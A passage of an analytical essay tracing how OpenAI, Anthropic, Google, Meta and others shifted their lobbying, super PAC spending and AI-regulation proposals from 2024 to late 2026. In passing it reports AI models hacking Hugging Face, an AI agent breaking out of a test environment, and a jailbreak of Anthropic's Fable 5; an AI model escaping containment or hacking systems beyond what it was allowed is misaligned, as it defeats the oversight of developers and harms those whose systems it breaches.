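If a firm stopped listing a bill in its lobbying filings after January 2025, that is weak evidence that its position changed, because every pending bill dies when a Congress ends. Legis1, a legislative database, lists four bills from OpenAI's filings, including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Both were introduced in the Congress that ended in January 2025, so OpenAI would have stopped listing those versions regardless of its position on them.

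New entries in lobbying filings are more informative, but mostly about the government's agenda. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2025 covered "woke AI", the GAIN AI Act (a bill on chip exports) and the orders that accompanied Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A Democratic president would be unlikely to issue an order on "woke AI". Companies have to lobby on whatever the government proposes, so the issues Anthropic listed would have changed even if its views had not.

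### Lobbyists from both parties

OpenAI's three outside lobbying firms through 2025 were DLA Piper, Akin Gump and Miller Strategies. Republican fundraiser Jeff Miller's firm, Miller Strategies, earned the most of the three, $680,000. DLA Piper's lobbyists included Tony Samp, whom ProPublica lists as a former adviser to Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich. According to Congress.wiki, OpenAI also used Mercury Public Affairs, where its lobbyist was former Democratic congresswoman Cheri Bustos.

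Anthropic had four in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, and seven by the start of 2026. Three of the seven had worked for Republicans, including one in Trump's first White House. Three had worked for Democrats, including Benjamin Merkel, who was Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. The seventh is listed as having worked for a House committee, with no party given.

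Anthropic hired a former Republican chief of staff in 2025. It also hired Justin Maturo, who left a Democratic congressman's office in January 2026, when Republicans still controlled both chambers of Congress. A firm that courted only those in power would have hired mostly Republicans after Trump's inauguration. But Maturo's hiring doesn't show that Anthropic was indifferent to power, because most bills need some Democratic votes in the Senate and the midterms were ten months away.

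### Did spending follow the change of party?

If the change of party drove lobbying, spending should have jumped in the first half of 2025. The half-year totals only partly support this explanation.

| Half-year | OpenAI | Growth | Anthropic | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | $0.82 million | | $0.25 million | |
| July to December 2024 | $0.94 million | 15% | $0.47 million | 88% |
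| January to June 2025 | $1.18 million | 26% | $1.28 million | 172% |
| July to December 2025 | $1.81 million | 53% | $1.85 million | 45% |
| January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | 23% | $3.53 million | 91% |

Anthropic's spending grew fastest in the half-year after Trump took office, but most of that increase came between April and June, when the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws and the administration was preparing to withdraw the chip export rule. Anthropic opposed both moves. OpenAI's spending grew modestly in that half-year and twice as fast in the next.

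Anthropic's largest dollar increase in lobbying spending came in the first half of 2026, with no change of government. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* linked the company's growing lobbying to its conflict with the administration, and a company in a dispute with the Pentagon needs more lobbyists whichever party is in power.

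The number of people lobbying on AI also began to rise well before Trump returned. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 1,332 lobbyists who worked on AI for any client in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. The number grew by 66 percent under Biden in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and by only 15 percent in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term.

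The firms also had more legislation to lobby on, with at least 99 AI bills before the current Congress by October 2026, according to POGO. US companies usually lobby more in the year after an inauguration anyway. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from the firms' expansion and the volume of AI legislation. The change of party more clearly affected what they lobbied about.

### The super PACs and their donors

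Three groups of political committees spent money connected to the frontier firms in the 2026 elections.

| Group | Main donors | Aim | Candidates backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws | Both parties |
| Meta's two committees | Meta, "tens of millions" each | Influence over state elections | State candidates |
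| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stronger safeguards | Both parties |

The OpenAI money in the super PAC Leading the Future came from Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife, not from the company. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave more than enough for the super PAC to have interests separate from OpenAI's. Its spending is good evidence of what Brockman wanted but weaker evidence of OpenAI's position. Even so, Leading the Future is often described as OpenAI's super PAC. When its first three candidates won Republican primaries in March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) predicted "three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers".

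Meta pledged company money to two committees, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state candidates across the country, according to Issue One and the Brennan Center, two groups that study money in politics. Funding state elections fits Meta's opposition to both of California's frontier safety bills. State legislators would still matter to Meta if Congress failed to override their laws.

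Anthropic also gave company money, but restricted its use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported the first gift in February, and a second $20 million followed in July. Although that headline refers to candidates, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave to a nonprofit associated with Public First and barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

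This restriction may matter less than it appears. Suppose a group has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a donor then pays for all the education, the group can spend its whole $20 million on elections without breaking the donor's condition.

The $40 million is about five times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to mid-2026. It funded opposition to a network whose main aim was to override state laws. The president shared that aim, so the gift probably lost Anthropic some favour with him. That makes it better evidence of conviction than a letter. But critics see a commercial motive, as they did with OpenAI's licensing proposal in 2023. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, as saying that companies benefit from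 regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

### Gifts to both parties

Companies commonly give to both parties to protect themselves whichever one governs, so these donations reveal little about what a firm believes. In April 2026 Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, a committee that collects voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and gives to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) noted that many large corporations have such committees.

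Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to the Brennan Center. A firm would give that much to avoid offending a new president, even if it had preferred his opponent.

The Brockmans' $25 million gift to a super PAC that supports Trump is harder to explain as insurance, because it is so large and went to one side. It fits strategic positioning, since Trump was already in office and could help or hurt OpenAI. It may also reflect the couple's own politics.

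### The campaign against Alex Bores

Election spending shows a donor's policy goals most clearly when the target's party does not matter to the donor. The most expensive example is the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The seat was safely Democratic, so defeating him could not help Republicans win the House.

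Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the support at $19 million, counting other groups that favour AI safety. Sledge's lower total of $21.3 million for both networks is still 42 percent of their spending in the primaries.

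Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and said on election night that he would not be "taking my cues" from either company. Leading the Future had therefore replaced one supporter of regulation with another. Its campaign could still succeed if it frightened other state legislators out of sponsoring similar bills, but Axios doubted in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the campaign would make candidates abandon the issue.

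OpenAI welcomed the amended RAISE Act in December 2025. By April 2026, a Democratic committee funded mostly by Leading the Future had spent $2 million against the act's sponsor, according to the Campaign Finance Dashboard. OpenAI could have sincerely accepted the weakened law while its president opposed the man who wrote the stricter version. But legislators considering sponsoring the next bill would probably have paid more attention to the campaign than to the company's praise.

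OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but Leading the Future kept spending that autumn to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Either Brockman and OpenAI wanted different things, or the network had not yet adjusted to the company's new position.

### Primary victories and the November results

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed in the primaries had won, two had not yet had their elections, and one, Illinois Democrat Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

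These figures are poor evidence of influence, because a committee can raise its success rate by giving to candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future was modelled, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle. After the New York primary, they mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The committees may also have wanted the gratitude of likely winners, which costs less in a safe seat.

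The November results were bad for both networks' Republicans. These were some of the races they had entered:

| Race | Network's choice | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham, Republican | $4.8 million | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
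| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First for Rhett Marques, Republican | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts, Republican | $263,000, in the primary | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First against Gabe Evans, Republican | $600,000 | Evans lost |

The South Carolina amounts come from Stan, and the rest come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Buckhout was one of the three primary winners whom Axios had expected to reach Congress.

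Public First supported Republicans in Alabama and Nebraska but opposed one in Colorado, a pattern that is hard to explain by party loyalty. Leading the Future also supported candidates from both parties, including $560,000 for the Illinois Democrat Melissa Bean. Both networks seem to have cared more about how useful a candidate would be on AI than about which party won.

Democrats won across the country, and several of these Republicans would probably have lost without AI money, so their losses do not show that it backfired. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

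## Spring and summer 2026: the Trump administration turns toward oversight

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration began to want the kind of AI oversight it had spent a year dismantling. Republicans still held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so a change of party cannot explain why a firm changed its position that summer. The firm could have been responding to the administration's new stance or to the AI model that prompted that stance.

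### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. Early in 2026, it refused to amend its Defense Department contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models. It wanted to rule out uses including fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

The administration then tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that may endanger government systems, and the dispute went to court. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another was trying to give agencies more access to the newest one. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

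The refusal gets no score on the strength scale because it concerned what a customer may do with a model, not what the law should require of developers. It is still evidence of commitment, because Anthropic risked its federal business and the goodwill of the government that could regulate it, and did not give way when it was penalized.

Some of Anthropic's rivals were cooperating more closely with the government. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models. That arrangement didn't involve weapons, so it doesn't show whether the three companies would have accepted the terms Anthropic refused.

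### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Anthropic's Mythos, the model that alarmed Washington, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its preview version found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. This ability can help defenders patch systems and attackers break into them. Anthropic therefore initially gave Mythos only to selected organisations, including security vendors, large technology companies and the US government, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

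Officials could assess the danger of Anthropic's Mythos themselves, because the National Security Agency was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. When Anthropic planned to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Platformer, citing the New York Times, reported in May that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release.

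Mythos was probably not the only cause. The Week's *AI*, summarising an article in The Verge, also cited the rules other countries were writing and the March departure of David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of trying to capture regulators.

Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). People who spoke to Semafor said that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop it. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for the voluntary vetting the order proposed.

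The draft would not have created a licence, so Musk and Zuckerberg were reportedly opposing a measure near the bottom of the strength scale. xAI had promised the government early access only weeks before. These accounts describe private lobbying and rely on anonymous sources, so they don't count as either firm's stated position. But they are a reason to be cautious about xAI's promise, which scores a 1.

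### The order of 2 June and two stronger proposals

On 2 June, Trump signed an order after all, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a secret benchmark of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the NSA would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

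Under the order, the review period starts before even a limited launch, although some news reports described it as a 30-day review before general release. The order, which scores a 1, also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico that the company was pleased with the order but wanted CAISI to run the evaluations (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By 5 June OpenAI had said it would comply, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

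OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the same day as the order, went well beyond it. OpenAI asked Congress to require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and skills to do it. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its own framework, under which developers would test their models, publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

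| | Trump's order | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary | Compulsory government tests before release | Compulsory tests by the developer, with regular outside review |
| Main risks | Hacking | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, AI that speeds up AI research | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Several options |
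| State laws on the same risks | Not mentioned | Overridden once the federal framework is in place | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the proposal |
| Strength | 1 | 3 | 3, at the upper end |

As late as October 2025, OpenAI had proposed only voluntary testing. Its new proposal called for compulsory tests, yearly independent audits and penalties for breaking the rules. It also recommended California's SB 53 as part of the foundation for federal law, ten months after OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom for a way around it. The proposal came a month before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so that incident can't explain the company's return to supporting compulsory rules.

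Under the testing requirement, a developer may release a model without penalty if CAISI misses a legal deadline because it lacks people or computers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and cited an estimate that it needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

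The institute also worried that state rules could disappear before the federal ones worked. Congress can override state laws in a single vote, but the tests, definitions and qualified assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on would take years to develop. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the "comprehensive federal framework in place", but Congress can enact a framework long before anyone can run the tests.

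Anthropic's proposal went further than anything the company had asked for before. Under it, a government agency could fine developers, bar them from deploying further models until they corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The proposal scores below a 4 because developers would not need permission for each release. Anthropic also presented the blocking powers as a range of options and accepted that lawmakers might begin with lighter ones.

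In March 2025, Anthropic had made compulsory tests conditional on evidence of critical security risks, which Mythos later provided. Anthropic then strengthened its request, as would be expected if it were responding to changed circumstances, though it had itself built the model that met the condition.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had by then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, two days after the company asked for a legal power to block dangerous models, the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access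 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said a user had asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models.

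This is Anthropic's account of a secret dispute in which it had a great deal to lose. However, the warning that set off the order came from Amazon, whose chief executive had raised concerns with the Treasury secretary, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

Anthropic complied, and in the same statement repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic thus kept its position when the government blocked its product, which is a harder test than supporting a hypothetical regulator in 2023.

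But the law Anthropic wanted might well have spared Fable 5. One safeguard in its framework, which Anthropic listed as optional, would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on a listed violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator. A jailbreak that officials discovered themselves would not obviously qualify. The safeguard protects companies from a hostile government, but it would also make a competent government wait for someone else to confirm a risk it had found.

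On 26 June the administration allowed Mythos 5 to go to more than 100 approved companies. Commerce lifted the export restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### The limited launch of Sol

OpenAI announced its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, but only about 20 approved partners could use it. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and limited the launch at the government's request. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI submitted the names of customers and the government gave feedback.

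Sol had not crossed the threshold for critical hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack. The government was therefore more cautious than OpenAI's rules required. OpenAI added that it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmarks could not capture every way of using it.

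OpenAI went along with the request but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default". This objection was consistent with its 2 June proposal, which would have let CAISI test Sol but not choose who could use it. The limited launch does not change OpenAI's score.

The wide release followed in July. Altman called the negotiations "a very productive process" on CNBC, while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Lehane was more critical, writing on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that neither an "undefined federal process" nor a patchwork of state laws would produce a coherent safety regime. The administration completed its voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

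### Google and Microsoft in July

Google's nearest equivalent to the OpenAI and Anthropic proposals came from Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. On 14 July he called for an industry-funded body, answerable to the US government, to screen the most advanced models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his text as a personal manifesto. Developers would share models 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

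ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reported that frontier models would have to pass the body's assessment. If a model could not launch without passing, the plan would score a 4, far from Google's position in March 2025. But Google's commitment as a company in 2026 was its promise of early access in May.

Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Hassabis's idea "important" and that Altman was among those who praised it. Such praise does not commit a company to any particular duty.

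| Firm | 2025 | Score | May to July 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary partnership with the government | 1 | Compulsory government tests, without a veto | 3 |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests if there was evidence of critical risks; later, published testing policies | 3 with a condition, then 2 | Compulsory tests and a power to block | 3, upper end |
| Google | Voluntary tests | 1 | Voluntary early access; Hassabis personally wanted models screened | 1 for the firm, up to 4 for Hassabis |
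| Microsoft | No approval before release | Below 4 | Voluntary early access; praise for Hassabis's plan | 1 |
| Meta | No restrictions on open models | 0 for open models | Private lobbying reported, by Zuckerberg | None |
| xAI | No general position on frontier rules | None | Voluntary early access; private lobbying reported, by Musk | 1 |

Critics of licensing in 2023 had warned that it would protect the leading companies, and that objection returned. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers did not. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups but not a large company that publishes its models' weights, such as Meta.

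### Informal pressure and Biden's reporting duty

Biden's executive order had required developers to report on their largest models but had never delayed a release. In 2026 the firms conceded much more, under rules that were mostly unwritten. The government used a legal order to force Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to take its best models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited Sol's launch after only a request.

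Industry and Republicans had regarded Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as overreach, according to Axios. By late June, executives at frontier firms were anonymously telling Politico that the Trump administration's new approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Industry representatives said companies were afraid to press the White House for clarity in case it retaliated with export controls. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* found that without clear rules, companies had to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy.

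Firms' public praise for the administration that summer is therefore poor evidence of what they thought. Altman may have been sincere when he used the words "very productive", but a chief executive would be expected to say that about officials who would soon review his next model.

A formal review can harm a company less than an informal one, even if it takes longer. A developer that expects a 30-day review can use the time to finish its own tests and prepare the launch. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for only 18 days, but this happened without warning and after customers had begun to rely on it. This gave firms a reason, largely unrelated to safety or flattery, to ask for legislation. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents leading AI companies, said the industry wanted a formal process to avoid "an ad hoc process and a one-off license".

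### Fear of the government, or of the models?

The summer's events could mean that firms follow whoever can hurt them, or that more dangerous models changed everyone's view at once. These explanations are hard to tell apart because, in the same few weeks, Mythos made the government keener on oversight and gave the firms a new reason to support it.

The timing is slight evidence that OpenAI was not just matching the government's stance. OpenAI published its proposal ten days before the export controls and more than three weeks before Sol's launch, so neither can have caused it. OpenAI also asked for more than the administration did, although welcoming the voluntary order would have been enough to match the government's stance.

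Danger alone does not explain OpenAI's position either. In 2023 it wanted licences for its most capable future models. By 2026 it was warning of AI systems that speed up their own development, yet its proposal explicitly ruled out giving the government power to approve or block them. If OpenAI's position depended only on how dangerous it thought AI was, it should have asked for at least as much oversight as in 2023. The proposal also included an end to state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI had wanted this since 2024, and it had become more valuable as New York and Illinois followed California.

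Anthropic is the worst fit for the theory that firms follow whoever can hurt them. The government hurt it twice in six months, over military use and then over Fable 5, and both times it did what the law required and kept its position. Its proposal includes a clause that would forbid an agency to penalise a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or evaluation record. Anthropic's experience may have influenced that clause, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

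Google and Microsoft are harder to judge. Both offered early access after Mythos appeared and the White House began to reconsider, and Hassabis published his plan after the government had intervened against two of Google's competitors.

Meta and xAI suggest that not every firm changed its position at once. Their chief executives had seen the same reports about Mythos as everyone else, but if the accounts of May are right, they still tried to stop a voluntary order. They were not defying the administration, because the president disliked regulation too. The White House was divided, so a firm could please Trump by opposing oversight or please his security officials by supporting it.

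## The November 2026 midterms: positions before and after Democrats won Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The Republican White House had already moved toward oversight that summer. By 1 December Democrats had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

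Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers from 3 January 2027, so they will largely decide which bills get a hearing and which executives testify. Senator Ed Markey wrote on election night that somebody would have to "plant new forests" to make the paper for all the subpoenas. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House.

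New laws will be harder to pass because Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even a bill that Trump likes will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, including four Republicans. For a firm that annoys the new majority, a subpoena is therefore a more immediate risk than a new law.

The Democratic majority may not act together on AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) pointed out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that very different kinds of Democrats had won, with little consensus among them. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. If several committees share responsibility for AI, a firm can look for the friendliest one.

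Writers disagree about how much AI contributed to the result. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credited the victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The firms' behaviour depends more on how much the winners believe AI contributed than on how much it did.

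### Moving before power does

The firms could anticipate the result. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* on 9 October that Democrats were increasingly likely to take both chambers. A firm engaged in strategic positioning has no reason to wait until the new members take their seats before adjusting to the Congress it expects.

The earlier formula can illustrate this if the firm responds to Congress's expected stance instead of its present one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present Congress is at −2 and a Democratic one would be at +2. The firm's conviction is 2, its weight is 0.5 and circumstances do not change.

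| Chance of a Democratic win | Expected stance of Congress | Firm's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | −2 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 percent, after the vote | 2 | 3 |

The hypothetical firm makes nine-tenths of its change in position before anyone votes. A real firm that asked for the same rules in October and late November could therefore have already changed its position to suit the expected winner. The comparison has to start before a Democratic win looked likely. For 2026 that probably means the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model was giving every firm another reason to reconsider its position.

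A firm that expects the next Congress to be stricter may also want the present one to legislate first. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and wanted Congress to pass them before it adjourned, while Republicans would still have controlled both chambers (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The request is equally consistent with alarm about its own models and with a preference for having Republicans write the law. Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats worried Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and January.

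### OpenAI's plan for the week after the vote

Two days before the election, Axios reported that OpenAI would begin a campaign right after the vote to "get in sync with the new Washington". The campaign's main safety proposal was "speed limits", meaning new mandatory safeguards on the most powerful AI systems to keep people in control of them. OpenAI would also lobby Congress more aggressively. The campaign's three other parts were agreements with communities near data centres, help for workers and small businesses, and American leadership on global standards. OpenAI also wanted people to call its data centres "AI compute campuses".

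Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave Axios two explanations for the campaign. He called election day an "electoral portal from one era to the next", which comes close to admitting strategic positioning, though planning for a new Congress is not improper. He also said that OpenAI's priorities, and its urgency about frontier safety, were a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities", which is the changed-circumstances explanation.

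Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August. That starting date supports his second explanation, since OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July and the company asked California to strengthen its safety law in August. But holding the proposals until after the election supports his first. If a safeguard is urgent because models are becoming dangerous, there is no safety reason to delay it, though there may be a practical one, since Congress does little in the last weeks of a campaign.

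But OpenAI had not kept much in the drawer. Axios noted that some of the proposals were repackaged, and the company had published its main ideas on frontier safety in September:

- On 9 September it asked Congress to require testing, independent assessment, incident reports and what Stanciuc called evaluation "gates" before deployment.
- By 15 September Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, adding that pacing was not the same as stopping, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*.
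- On 21 September, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it proposed national and international standards that fit together, with common measurements and a shared way to report incidents. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, noted that this followed talks between the United States and China.
- On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.

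OpenAI's score on the strength scale depends on whether a regulator could keep a "gate" shut after the tests are finished. That would be a veto, which OpenAI had ruled out in June. If the gate opens whatever the tests find, OpenAI is still asking for mandatory testing. OpenAI's score stays at 3.

### What was new on 30 November

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the speed limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a lab should pass each capability threshold only after showing that it has enough safeguards.

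| | OpenAI in September | OpenAI on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for going further | Safety documentation before continuing a training run | Evidence of safeguards before passing a capability threshold |
| Speed | OpenAI would slow down by itself | AI labs would share limits on capability |
| Measurement | Common measurements | Perplexity, a score for predicting text |
| Who would impose it | Congress, for the national rules | The labs, by agreement |

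The main addition is the shared ceiling on capability. The demand for evidence before going further predates the election, but OpenAI applied it to training runs in September and to thresholds in November.

OpenAI's choice of perplexity makes the proposal more concrete. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gave the four words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

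OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. To use perplexity as a legal threshold, labs would have to agree on the text and on how models divide it into pieces, because the score depends on both. A model can also become more capable through reinforcement learning or better tools without predicting ordinary text any better. OpenAI's September proposal was about reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the training that had worried the company two months earlier.

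As Constantin reported, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Axios had led readers to expect mandatory safeguards. On its own, an agreement among labs with no enforcer scores a 1, lower than OpenAI's September request to Congress. The two requests cover different things, so this isn't a retreat, but OpenAI's strongest demand for binding rules still dates from before the election.

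In September, OpenAI had also suspended the training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a test environment. It did so "at a real competitive cost", according to the post that Constantin summarised. This is the company's own account, and the pause was partly self-protection, since another escape could have been worse. Still, the pause is better evidence of concern about the models than anything in the November campaign, and a specific incident prompted it.

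Brockman's signature on the post is also informative, because he and his wife were among the main donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC that backed light regulation. In September, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's work on state laws with donations by Brockman, its president, to the super PAC, which wanted to override those laws. One explanation was that Brockman and the company wanted different things, but that is harder to believe now that he has signed a call for limits. Whether he keeps funding the super PAC would be better evidence of his views than the signature is.

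OpenAI was less accommodating about data centres. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 2 November, describes a memo in which Lehane warned that support for a data centre moratorium "could well be the 2028 version" of the 2002 vote for the Iraq war, meaning that a politician might regret it for years. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry, by Gage's count. OpenAI was willing to give communities more benefits from its data centres and a say in how it builds them, but it would not accept a moratorium.

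### Staff, money and tone

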